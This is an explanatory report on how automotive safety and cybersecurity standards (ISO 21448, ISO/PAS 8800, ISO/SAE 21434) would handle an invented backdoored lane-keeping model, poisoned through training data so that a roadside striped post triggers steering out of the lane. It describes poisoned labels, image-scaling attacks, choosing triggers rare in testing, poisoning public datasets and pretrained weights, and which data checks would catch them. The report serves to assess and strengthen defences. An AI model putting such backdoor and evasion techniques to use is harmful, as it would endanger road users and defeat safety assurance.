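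For unknown scenarios, the evidence must show with "sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the criterion. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* that the tests as a whole must represent the range of scenarios the car could meet. One method is to vary the details of a scenario, systematically or at random. Before release, the manufacturer must also set up a process for monitoring cars in use, since new triggering conditions may turn up later.

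Annex D.2 gives guidance on machine learning. Like all the annexes, it is informative, so a manufacturer can comply with the standard without following it. The standard's scope clause, which excludes attacks, also applies to the annex. ISO/PAS 8800 later extended both standards to AI.

### Where ISO 21448 sends deliberate attacks

The scope clause of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) excludes "cybersecurity threats" and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. The standard's definition of misuse also excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use meant to cause harm. A table in the introduction refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, leaves out security altogether because SOTIF "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks".

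But the same table makes the boundary less clear, because it places both functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure, within ISO 21448. The striped post in the invented example looks like passive infrastructure, and the model's response to it looks like an insufficiency in an AI algorithm. Putting up the post doesn't involve breaking into the car's computers. The tampering that may count as a break-in happened months earlier, in a supplier's training data.

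*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, but argues that SOTIF work should consider them too, since malicious signs and obstacles are part of the environment a car drives in. Werling and colleagues warn more generally that the division between standards can leave gaps in responsibility. With a poisoned lane-keeping model, the safety team could assume the security team had checked the training data, while the security team concentrated on networks and software updates.

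### What failure-free driving can prove

Suppose a hazard occurs at random, at a constant rate of $r$ events per kilometre. The probability of driving $d$ kilometres without an event is $e^{-rd}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$, a manufacturer needs to drive far enough that a car with rate $r$ would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through without an event:

$$e^{-rd}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

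If one event occurs during the test, the distance needed rises to about $4.7/r$. The table shows how quickly the distances grow, assuming 100 test cars that each drive 500 km a day.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free distance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 6 days |
| 1 per 10 million km | 30 million km | 600 days |
| 1 per billion km | 3 billion km | 164 years |

A lane-keeping system with an attentive driver needs only a modest safety target because the driver will handle most failures. Werling and colleagues give the example of one failure per 1,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or 270,000 km at 90 km/h. A system without a driver to fall back on needs a much lower rate. Werling and colleagues call trying to prove safety by mileage alone the "approval trap" because it would take a large fleet and many years.

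One proposal is to test components separately and combine the results. In the example given, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as much data.

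### Why a chosen trigger defeats the calculation

Similar reasoning applies to individual tests. If each test has a probability $p$ of including a certain trigger, then $N$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is one in a million, the chance of missing the trigger is 37% after a million tests and 5% after three million. Real tests would miss the backdoor more often, because these percentages are correct only if the backdoor works every time the trigger appears and somebody always notices.

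For a natural hazard, $p$ also describes how often customers will meet it, provided the tests resemble ordinary driving. The probability that the tests miss a condition and that a given later drive then includes it is

$$p(1-p)^N\le\frac{1}{N+1}\left(\frac{N}{N+1}\right)^N\approx\frac{1}{eN}$$

With a million tests, this probability is at most about 1 in 2.7 million for any $p$, because the tests will probably catch a common condition, and a condition rare enough to be missed will also be rare on the road. If there were 10,000 rare conditions, each at the worst possible value of $p$, up to about 0.4% of drives could still include one that the tests had missed. More testing still reliably lowers the limit.

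An attacker can make a trigger far more common on the road than in the tests. If $p$ is the probability that a test drive includes the trigger and $q$ is the probability that a drive after release does, the probability that $N$ test drives all miss the trigger and a later drive includes it is $q(1-p)^N$. The attacker keeps the trigger away from the tests, so $p$ is effectively zero, and then puts it beside a road, so $q$ is close to one for every car that passes. The result is close to one whether $N$ is a thousand or a billion.

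Suppose the carmaker in the invented example has sold 100,000 cars that each drive 40 km a day, and has shown that the lane-keeping system fails less than once per 10 million km. The fleet drives 4 million km a day, so the carmaker should expect fewer than 0.4 failures a day. Then somebody puts up the striped post on a road that 200 of these cars use daily. If the backdoor works every time, there are 200 failures a day, more than 500 times as many as expected. The carmaker measured the failure rate correctly, but only on roads without the post.

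Testing limits the attacker's choice of trigger. If striped posts appeared in one test in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in 50,000 tests would be only 0.7%. So a careful attacker would avoid common triggers, such as the mud spots that Zhang and colleagues used, and pick an unusual object or an unusual arrangement of ordinary ones.

### Treating a backdoor as an unknown triggering condition

A SOTIF engineer could reply that making the car safe doesn't require knowing why a model misbehaves. ISO's definition of a triggering condition doesn't mention intent, so the striped post counts as one. The backdoor would then be an area 3 hazard, and the engineer would try to find it and design the car so that a wrong steering command does little harm.

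*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the SOTIF improvement cycle to study which parts of a system fail when an attacker compromises some of its sensors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a study of lane-keeping assistance that begins with hazardous control actions, such as steering when the car should go straight. Such an analysis can be useful even if the engineer never discovers what causes them.

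The definition of a performance insufficiency fits less well. ISO describes it as a limitation of technical capability, but the poisoned model is capable of staying in its lane when the post is there and has learned to do something else. This matters little to an engineer designing safeguards, but it could matter to an assessor deciding whether a carmaker should have dealt with backdoors under ISO 21448.

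A search could in principle find the post. In a simulator with 1,000 roadside objects, each of which can stand in 20 positions, testing every object in every position would take 20,000 runs, or about 56 hours at ten seconds each. This would expose the backdoor if the simulator included a similar post and its image looked real enough to activate the backdoor. A trigger made of two objects, like the cones that Han and colleagues used, is much harder to find. There are about 190 million ways to place two different objects, and testing them all would take one computer 60 years. A thousand computers could finish in about three weeks, but an attacker could make the search far longer by using three objects.

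Limiting the damage is more promising. In the invented example, the car starts out pointing three degrees off course and crosses the line about 0.6 seconds later. If the car is instead driving straight and a limiter holds its sideways acceleration to 1 m/s², it takes $\sqrt{2\times0.8/1}\approx1.3$ seconds to cover the 0.8 metres to the line. A driver with both hands on the wheel might correct the error in that time, but one looking at a phone probably wouldn't. The limiter works equally well whether the bad command comes from a backdoor, low sun or a software bug.

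Smoothing the model's output over several camera frames would help less. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a single wrong frame is rarely dangerous and that persistent errors usually cause the danger. A car at 90 km/h travels about 32 metres in 1.3 seconds, and a camera could easily see a roadside post from further away than that. The trigger could therefore stay in view, and keep producing wrong commands, long enough to take the car over the line.

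If the driver isn't watching, the car needs a second way to check its position, and the value of that check depends on how independent it is of the first. In the three-sensor example, suppose a backdoor makes the camera, which missed no pedestrians in the tests, miss everyone who carries a certain bag. The car then fails to brake for them whenever either of the other two sensors misses them, which happens about 0.5% of the time. That is about 455 times the original estimate, but the car still brakes for about 199 out of 200 of them. If the bag also makes a second sensor fail, the car never brakes for these pedestrians.

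Lane keeping offers fewer independent checks, because an ordinary radar can't detect painted lines. A carmaker might add a second camera model, or compare the car's position with a detailed map. Two camera models from different suppliers may not be independent, because both suppliers may have started from the same pretrained weights or bought images from the same vendor. ISO 26262 calls it a common cause failure when several elements fail because of a single event or root cause.

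Monitoring after release could also help. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the monitoring that ISO 21448 describes can include recordings of unexpected driver takeovers. With 200 affected cars a day, a cluster of takeovers beside one post might stand out within a day or two. But an attacker who put up the post for ten minutes to target one particular car would cause only one takeover or crash.

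The SOTIF reply is therefore convincing about safeguards but much weaker about estimating risk. Under ISO 21448, developers have to judge how likely a triggering condition is, and they can't use traffic data to estimate how likely somebody is to put up a post. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they instead rate how feasible an attack is. The safeguards also depend on information that a carmaker may not have. An engineer looking for common causes under ISO 26262 could list shared training data, but would need to know which weights and datasets each supplier used, and a sealed camera unit may come without that record.

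## ISO/PAS 8800: data and assurance for AI in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, has a clause on how developers should specify, check and maintain their data. A supplier that followed it would examine the poisoned images in the invented example much more closely than one that followed only ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. The supplier might still miss them, depending on which checks it chose, because the specification seems to have been written with accidental errors in mind.

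### How it extends the older standards

According to ISO, the specification adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of AI systems and extends concepts from ISO 21448 to address their performance limits. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. The specification applies whether AI carries out a function or acts as a safety mechanism for something else.

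*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, explains what ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 each cover. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained models inside it. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function, its non-AI parts and any AI components that are not models. In the lane-keeping example, the network would come under ISO/PAS 8800 and the steering limiter under ISO 26262.

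Code that shrinks camera images before they reach the network would probably stay under ISO 26262 too. This matters because the subtler attack by Han and colleagues exploits the shrinking. The code works as specified and the label matches the full-size image, so an engineer has to check the code and the labelled images together to notice anything wrong.

Hazard analysis covers the whole vehicle. Werling and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the carmaker has already translated an acceptable level of vehicle risk into targets for the AI component, such as an error rate. A supplier given only an error rate has no particular reason to consider attackers.

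In its introduction, ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project therefore relies heavily on its assurance argument, a structured set of claims and evidence that the system is acceptably safe. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, O'Brien (2025), a safety engineer at the certification company exida, welcomes the freedom companies have to develop their own techniques but notes that the industry has not yet agreed how to meet the requirements.

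### Whether it covers deliberate tampering

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, as given in ISO's catalogue, lists three sources of risk in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A backdoor would probably count as an output insufficiency, because the model produces a dangerous output even though no part has failed. Clause 6.7 covers how causes lead to errors, classes of root cause, and the classification of errors by their effect on safety.

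A wrong steering command is equally dangerous whether it comes from careless labelling or sabotage. A developer who blames carelessness will correct the labels and perhaps retrain the annotators, but one who suspects sabotage should also stop trusting everything else from the supplier of the labelled data.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 has a table of five related publications, which omits the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. A table in ISO 21448 does refer readers to that standard. However, the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't repeat ISO 21448's exclusion of cybersecurity threats, so a safety team could treat poisoning as part of its job without contradicting the scope.

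No heading in the specification's contents list mentions security, attacks or poisoning. Two detailed secondary accounts also suggest that the specification does not address these topics. One of them, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), restates what the specification requires for safety requirements, design, data and testing, and none of the restated requirements mentions an attacker. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO committee responsible for the specification.

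Engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm wrote the other account, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025). They list integrity among the specification's dataset properties, but interpret it as controls against data corruption or processing errors. They leave protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised changes to future research.

Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, however, lists cybersecurity among the areas the specification addresses, including the protection of AI algorithms from malicious attacks. No clause heading matches that description. The text could still mention the topic in passing, but the more detailed accounts give no sign of a requirement to look for poisoned data.

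### What developers must do with their data

Clause 11 requires developers to define a life cycle for each dataset, from gathering the data to maintaining it. According to Hawkins, they must also analyse the dataset for insufficiencies, find the root causes, and judge whether each insufficiency could violate a safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements to prevent or reduce these insufficiencies. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that safety requirements and dataset requirements must be traceable in both directions. An engineer should be able to start from "the car stays in its lane" and find the data requirements that support it, or start from a data requirement and find the safety requirement it supports.

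Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Traceability could help most after an attack. If a supplier knows which vendor provided each image, it can remove a suspect vendor's images and retrain.

The analysis step gives a team a good opportunity to consider deliberate data poisoning, if it chooses to. In a hazard and operability study, one of the methods Abbaspour and colleagues describe, the team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For a steering label, "wrong" might lead the team to list a faulty sensor, a delay between the camera and steering recordings, or a tired annotator. The team could also list a dishonest data vendor, and would then need a countermeasure if the vendor's wrong labels could take the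 car out of its lane. Safety engineers working without security colleagues might well list only accidental causes.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* describes the life cycle as applying to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. The list does not include reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, although researchers have planted backdoors in driving policies trained that way.

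General AI standards also cover data. The 2025 survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* lists the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. The survey finds that the car industry has not yet adopted the data-driven, iterative processes that are becoming more common in general AI standards.

### Which checks would expose the poisoned images

Hawkins's worked example is a traffic-sign detector for UK roads, built from about 52,000 images taken in Germany. The developers set five example data requirements, which a supplier of lane-keeping systems could easily adapt.

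The developers first require images to resemble those from the car's own camera. Poisoned images would pass, since they can come from that camera. Next, the developers remove German signs that don't appear on UK roads. A similar rule for roadside objects might remove the striped posts, but only by chance. The developers also balance the number of examples of each sign, which would not reveal a wrong steering label.

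The data must also cover every workable combination of six features, such as rain, fog and glare. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives at most 1,728 combinations. None of them involves a striped post, so a lane-keeping dataset could meet this requirement without any correctly labelled images of one.

The remaining requirement concerns the accuracy of labels. The developers train the people who draw boxes around signs, then check a random sample of their work. This check has a real chance of exposing the poisoned images. If reviewers inspect a share $s$ of the dataset, notice a bad label with probability $d$, and the dataset contains $k$ poisoned images, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

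$$P=1-(1-sd)^k$$

In one of Han and colleagues' tests, 20 of 3,626 images were poisoned. A reviewer who inspected 100 images and never missed a bad label would have about a 43% chance of finding a poisoned one. Inspecting 500 would raise the chance to 95%. But a steering label is a number attached to a picture, and a three-degree error is easy to miss. If reviewers noticed one in ten of the bad labels they inspected, they would have about a 24% chance of finding a poisoned image among 500.

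The sample should grow with the dataset. Suppose an attacker puts 250 poisoned images into a set of ten million, and reviewers recognise every bad label they see. Inspecting 10,000 images gives a 22% chance of finding at least one, while inspecting 1% of the dataset, or 100,000 images, gives 92%. If an attacker needs a roughly constant number of examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a sample of fixed size will become less likely to catch the poisoning as datasets grow.

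Computers can check every image, but simple rules won't catch poisoned data. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 fails because only 9,500 have annotations. A poisoned image with a wrong label would still count as annotated, and a poisoned steering angle of three degrees would pass any sensible range check.

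Comparing labels with independent evidence is more promising. Abbaspour and colleagues describe an automated check that uses image-segmentation models to find annotation errors. For steering labels, a supplier could compare each angle with the path the car took in the following frames. If the label points out of the lane but the car carried on straight, somebody altered the label or made a mistake. The check would miss an attacker who really swerved past the post while recording.

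Detecting near-duplicate images might also help find poisoned data. Developers already try to avoid near-identical images being shared between the training and test sets, because they inflate test scores. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that finds such images by comparing compact fingerprints of their appearance. If an attacker made poisoned images by pasting posts into copies of ordinary ones, the same method could reveal pairs of nearly identical images with different steering labels.

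| Check | Altered steering labels on images with a post | Images that change when shrunk, with labels that look right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images, missing labels, permitted values | Pass | Pass |
| Match with the car's camera, coverage of weather and light | Pass | Pass |
| Human review of a random sample | May fail, depending on the sample and the reviewer | Pass, unless reviewers see the shrunken image |
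| Independent model labels every image | Likely to fail if the error is large enough | Pass at full size, likely to fail after shrinking |
| Comparison with the car's later path | Fail, unless the attacker really swerved | Pass if the path matches the full-size image |
| Search for near-identical images | Fail if the attacker pasted posts into copies | May fail if the originals are also in the dataset |
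| Digital fingerprints of the files | Pass if the poisoning came before delivery | Pass if the poisoning came before delivery |

The way developers split the data can also make internal test results slightly favour a poisoned model. In Hawkins's example, they set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If a supplier did the same with a dataset containing 20 poisoned images, about four would land in the test set with the attacker's labels. A backdoored model that steered out of the lane on those four would be scored as correct, and a clean model would be scored as wrong.

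Hawkins also calls for people outside the development team to create a separate verification dataset. If the images come from a different source, this keeps the bad labels out of the final test, but the new set may contain no striped posts. The testers would need correctly labeled images of the post to expose the backdoor.

### Testing for behaviour nobody asked for

Clause 12 contains the requirement most relevant to backdoors. Hawkins reports that developers must provide evidence to support confidence in the absence of "unintended functionality and properties". A backdoor is unintended functionality, so an assessor could reasonably ask what the supplier had done to look for one.

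Functions nobody requested are harder to find in a neural network than in conventional software. In conventional software, O'Brien explains, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and measuring which code the tests have exercised helps engineers find such functions. They can't trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network in the same way. O'Brien quotes a note in clause 12 that relies on statistical tests for machine learning instead, but an attacker can defeat those tests by keeping the trigger out of the test data.

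A backdoored model could meet the thresholds in Hawkins's example. The detector must find the stop sign in 95% of frames that have one within 80 metres. A detector that missed every stop sign with a yellow sticker could still pass if such frames made up less than 5% of the test and it made few other mistakes. The developers also add artificial haze to images and find that the chosen model keeps its required accuracy up to a haze level of 0.5. A detector that failed only on signs with the sticker could produce much the same result.

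Developers must also use established methods for choosing test cases, such as error guessing, in which experienced engineers think of likely failures and test for them. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes shadows for obstacles. An engineer who had read about published attacks could add tests with stickers, traffic cones and roadside posts. This would take fairly little effort and would catch an attacker who used an obvious trigger, but it could never cover every possible trigger.

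Clause 13 calls for a safety analysis of the AI system. O'Brien lists fault trees among the suitable techniques. An engineer could put "car steers out of its lane" at the top of a fault tree and work down to possible causes, including altered training data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework*, the results can lead to new requirements on data collection, design and testing, so if the engineer suspects the training data, the supplier could have to re-examine it.

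### Pretrained weights, tools and the assurance argument

In Hawkins's example, the developers start training their detector from weights previously used in an autonomous truck, because the two vehicles see similar scenes and reusing the weights saves time and money. They log their development choices and the reasons for them. The example includes no check on who trained the weights or whether anybody altered them afterwards. The developers then train many candidate models and pick the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. If all the candidates started from the same poisoned weights, choosing between them on these measures would do little to remove a backdoor.

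Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools, so it seems the natural place to deal with a compromised software package. Showing that a tool works correctly does not rule out tampering, because a poisoned package could train accurate models and pass every functional test. A developer would also need to know where the package came from and whether it matched the published version.

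The standard is particularly weak on tools that use AI. Its scope excludes specific guidelines for them, as well as the development of AI elements outside the vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one such use, in which models label driving images automatically and people review the results. The general provisions of clause 15 would probably still apply to an automatic labeller. But an attacker who poisoned the labeller could give every striped post the wrong label without altering the carmaker's images.

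The results of this work go into the assurance argument, and Annex B gives an example structure. For the lane-keeping model, the main claim might be that it keeps the car in its lane often enough under specified conditions. Even if the model were poisoned, the supplier could support this claim by truthfully showing that the dataset meets its requirements, that the model meets its targets on independent test data, and that the car has a steering limiter.

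ISO's August 2024 draft includes assurance claim points, which mark places where developers give extra reasons to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A supplier could attach one to the test results and explain who had access to the dataset, how it checked the labels and where the pretrained weights came from. An assessor would then at least see that the argument depends on trustworthy data. However, the annex describing these points is only informative, like the annexes of ISO 21448.

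### Monitoring and retraining

Clause 14 covers the period after sale. According to O'Brien's summary, it requires a process for assuring AI safety in operation, in which the manufacturer identifies and evaluates safety-related events and acts on them where necessary. The contents list also includes regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining followed by new validation and approval. If several cars left their lane beside the same post, a manufacturer following this clause should investigate.

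Some monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data. Such a monitor might miss the striped post, because the poisoned training images contained similar posts and the monitor could have learned to treat them as normal. It might do better against an attack like BadVLA, whose trigger produces unusual internal features. O'Brien suggests checking whether new inputs map to the expected regions of a network's internal features, which could detect this kind of change.

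Retraining can repair a model or poison it again. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which developers collect a model's mistakes from the road, relabel them, then train and release a new version. After an incident, retraining on correctly labelled images of the post could weaken the backdoor. Adding only ordinary road images might not weaken it, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor in small models under some conditions.

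The flywheel also gives an attacker a way to get data into the training set. Because developers look for scenes the model handles badly, a strange scene staged in front of a customer's car may be more likely to be selected than an ordinary one. Manufacturers therefore need to check the labels on fleet recordings as carefully as those on purchased data.

### Related documents and the next edition

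ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2025), gives guidance on systems that can drive without constant supervision. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023), a March 2023 presentation by NVIDIA's head of regulatory affairs, gave the draft annex's title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". The published title mentions only safety. ISO may have moved the security material or just shortened the title, so the change doesn't prove that the annex leaves out attacks.

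The rest of ISO/TS 5083 does include some security. ISO's (2025) summary of the scope includes cybersecurity considerations, and one subclause covers cybersecurity monitoring related to the safety of automated driving systems. Such monitoring could help a manufacturer link a cluster of lane departures to an attack. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirement to check for poisoned data.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a general report on AI and functional safety in any industry, and its headings are more direct about attacks. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has sections of about a page or less each on malicious inputs, attacks on AI models, and protecting data and parameters. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several parts of this report for road vehicles. Its introduction lists safety properties, testing, development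 frameworks and redundant designs, but not the material on attacks.

The report is also only guidance, as Nemko Digital notes, but a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is being developed. Part 1 is to contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. O'Brien expects the report's content to become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. If the sections on attacks also become requirements, developers in other industries could face a safety requirement to protect training data before carmakers do.

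ISO's catalogue lists ISO/PAS 8800 at stage 90.92, which means that ISO has decided to revise it but the current edition remains published. The Serbian standards institute's record of ISO projects dates this stage to 10 February 2026. It also lists two preliminary projects, 8800-1 and 8800-2, both marked as abandoned, and no other replacement. Judging by the numbers, ISO may have planned to split the specification in two. ISO/TS 5083 has been at the same stage since December 2025.

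A few small changes could make a large difference. A revision could add tampering to the root causes that developers must consider, require a record of where data and pretrained weights came from, and refer to ISO/SAE 21434 for judging how feasible an attack is. Until then, a supplier that follows the specification carefully will have several good chances to find the striped posts but can still miss them.

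## ISO/SAE 21434: rating the risk of a poisoned model

ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning. Companies following the standard carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) and decide how to treat each risk they find. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies. UN Regulation 155 makes risk assessment a legal duty for carmakers that want type approval.

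The standard's definitions are broad enough to cover a poisoned model. It defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", which describes a backdoor well. (It also defines "trigger", but as a criterion for sorting incoming security information.) A team that thinks of data poisoning can therefore assess it like any other threat. The team's rating will depend heavily on its assumptions about the attacker.

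### From assets to a risk value

*Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig et al., 2022) explains the parts of a TARA. The last column of the table applies them to the invented lane-keeping model.

| Part of the TARA | What the team does | Lane-keeping example |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Lists what is worth protecting, and whether its confidentiality, integrity or availability matters | The lane-keeping model, whose integrity matters |
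| Damage scenarios | Describes the harm to road users if an asset loses that property | The car leaves its lane at 90 km/h and hits oncoming traffic |
| Threat scenarios | Describes what could cause the loss | Somebody alters training data so that the model steers out of the lane near a striped post |
| Impact | Rates the harm from negligible to severe for safety, finances, operation and privacy | Severe for safety |
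| Attack paths | Sets out the attacker's steps | Alter the data, wait until the model is in cars, put up the post |
| Feasibility | Rates how easy each path is, from very low to high | Depends on the attacker |
| Risk value | Combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Treatment | Avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk | Check the labels, or add an independent check on the car's position |

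The standard includes an example matrix in which the risk value for a severe impact is 2, 3, 4 or 5 as attack feasibility rises from very low to high. Each value is one lower for a major impact, which is the next level down. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the team can use the feasibility of the easiest path.

A team that decides to reduce a risk writes a cybersecurity goal, such as "nobody can alter the steering labels unnoticed". If the team retains or shares the risk, it records a cybersecurity claim explaining why this is acceptable.

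### Scoring the attacker's effort

Companies can choose how to rate an attack's feasibility. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes three example approaches from an annex to the standard. The most detailed, based on attack potential, gives points for five things an attacker needs, and more points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Example points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
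| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Points for time rise unevenly, so an attack that takes two months instead of one gets 13 more points, which can turn a high rating into a low one.

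Breier and Hou show how much this matters for attacks on vehicle hardware. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a check on a software update. The first person to develop the attack might need months, which gives 27 points and a very low feasibility rating. A follower who repeats the published method on a spare unit of the same hardware needs 11 points, which gives a high feasibility rating. Breier and Hou also cite industry engineers who found that the approach gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

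### Rating an insider

Suppose the attacker labels images for the supplier of the lane-keeping model and changes the steering labels on a few dozen images that show a striped post. The work takes less than a week (1 point) and needs somebody proficient in machine learning (3). The supplier's labelling process is confidential (7), and an office computer is enough (0). The attacker edits labels every day, so the window of opportunity is rated easy (1). The total is 12, so feasibility is high and the risk value is 5.

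Another team might argue that few people can edit the data and a reviewer could notice a strange label. If that team rates the window as difficult (10), the total rises to 21, feasibility falls to low, and the risk value falls to 3. The two teams could also disagree about the 7 points for knowledge, since the insider already has the confidential information. Without those points, the totals would be 5 and 14, which correspond to high and medium feasibility.

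### Rating an outsider

Suppose the supplier also trains on a public collection of driving recordings, and an outsider contributes several in which a car swerves past a striped post. If the supplier has said publicly that it uses this collection, the attacker needs no secret information (0). A proficient attacker (3) could follow a published method and make the recordings within a month (4), using an ordinary car and camera (0). The attacker has to contribute them before the supplier downloads its copy, so the window of opportunity is moderate (4). The total is 11, and the risk value is again 5.

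The risk is much lower if the supplier keeps its data sources confidential (7). The attacker then has to guess which collection to poison and design recordings that work with an unknown training procedure. A team could reasonably assume that this takes an expert (6) up to six months (17) and that the window of opportunity is difficult (10). The total is 40, so attack feasibility is very low and the risk value is 2.

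| | Insider, routine access | Insider, closely watched | Outsider, known data source | Outsider, unknown data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 21 | 11 | 40 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | High | Very low |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

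These totals leave out the time between the poisoning and the crash. The supplier has to train the model and the carmaker has to sell cars that contain it, which may take more than six months. If a team counted that as elapsed time, the insider with routine access would score 30 and the outsider who knows the data source would score 26, and both attacks would drop from high feasibility to very low. But waiting takes no skill or effort, so it's a poor reason to consider an attack difficult. Putting up the post at the end adds almost nothing to the score, because a layman could do it in a few minutes.

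One of the other example approaches rates an attack only by how the attacker reaches the target. Network access gets a high rating, access from nearby medium, local access low, and physical access very low. The outsider's upload would probably count as network access and the insider's edit as local, so the outsider would look more dangerous. If a team instead treated the roadside post as physical access, both attacks would get a very low rating, which would be misleading because the attacker never has to touch the car.

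### Which assumptions to use

Breier and Hou propose that teams rate hardware attacks as carried out by someone following a published method, and give a design no credit for resisting attack without evidence that it does. They want stronger evidence when the effects of a serious attack extend beyond one vehicle. Their method excludes supply chain tampering, where attackers have different opportunities and the evidence comes from different sources. The reasoning still seems to suit a poisoned model, because researchers have published several poisoning methods and every car of the same type may carry the same model.

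*RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024) reports measurements of the effort needed to plant a backdoor in a classifier of German road signs. The attack and training took about 1,037 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, which supports a low score for equipment. The result is weaker evidence for the time score, because the researchers already had the data and poisoned half of it, far more than an annotator could change unnoticed. They also concluded that they could not combine attack time, computing resources and number of steps into one figure for effort, although the attack-potential score does roughly that.

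For the insider, a high rating seems right unless the supplier can show that its access controls and label checks work. A penetration test, in which testers imitate a real attack, could check this. Testers could change some labels in a copy of the dataset and see whether anybody noticed. The outsider's rating is harder to settle because it depends on whether strangers can contribute to the collection and how the supplier filters what it downloads, and the carmaker may not know either.

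If both paths are possible, the easier one determines the risk value. The team still needs to analyse the other, because restricting who can edit labels would stop the insider but not poisoned recordings from the public collection.

### How the carmaker can change the result

A supplier and a carmaker may rate the same threat differently. Song, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, explain that suppliers know their own system in detail, while the carmaker knows what other systems in the vehicle could limit the damage. In one example, a supplier rates unintended acceleration as severe, but the carmaker lowers the rating to major because a central computer can detect the acceleration and keep the vehicle within safe limits. In another, the carmaker raises the impact of a missed software update from negligible to major.

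A carmaker could use the same reasoning for lane keeping. If a steering limiter gives the driver time to react, the carmaker might lower the impact from severe to major. The risk value for the outsider who doesn't know the data source would then fall from 2 to 1. For threat scenarios with a risk value of 1, the standard lets companies omit its requirements on the cybersecurity concept, product development and validation. They still have to treat the risk, but can do so less rigorously.

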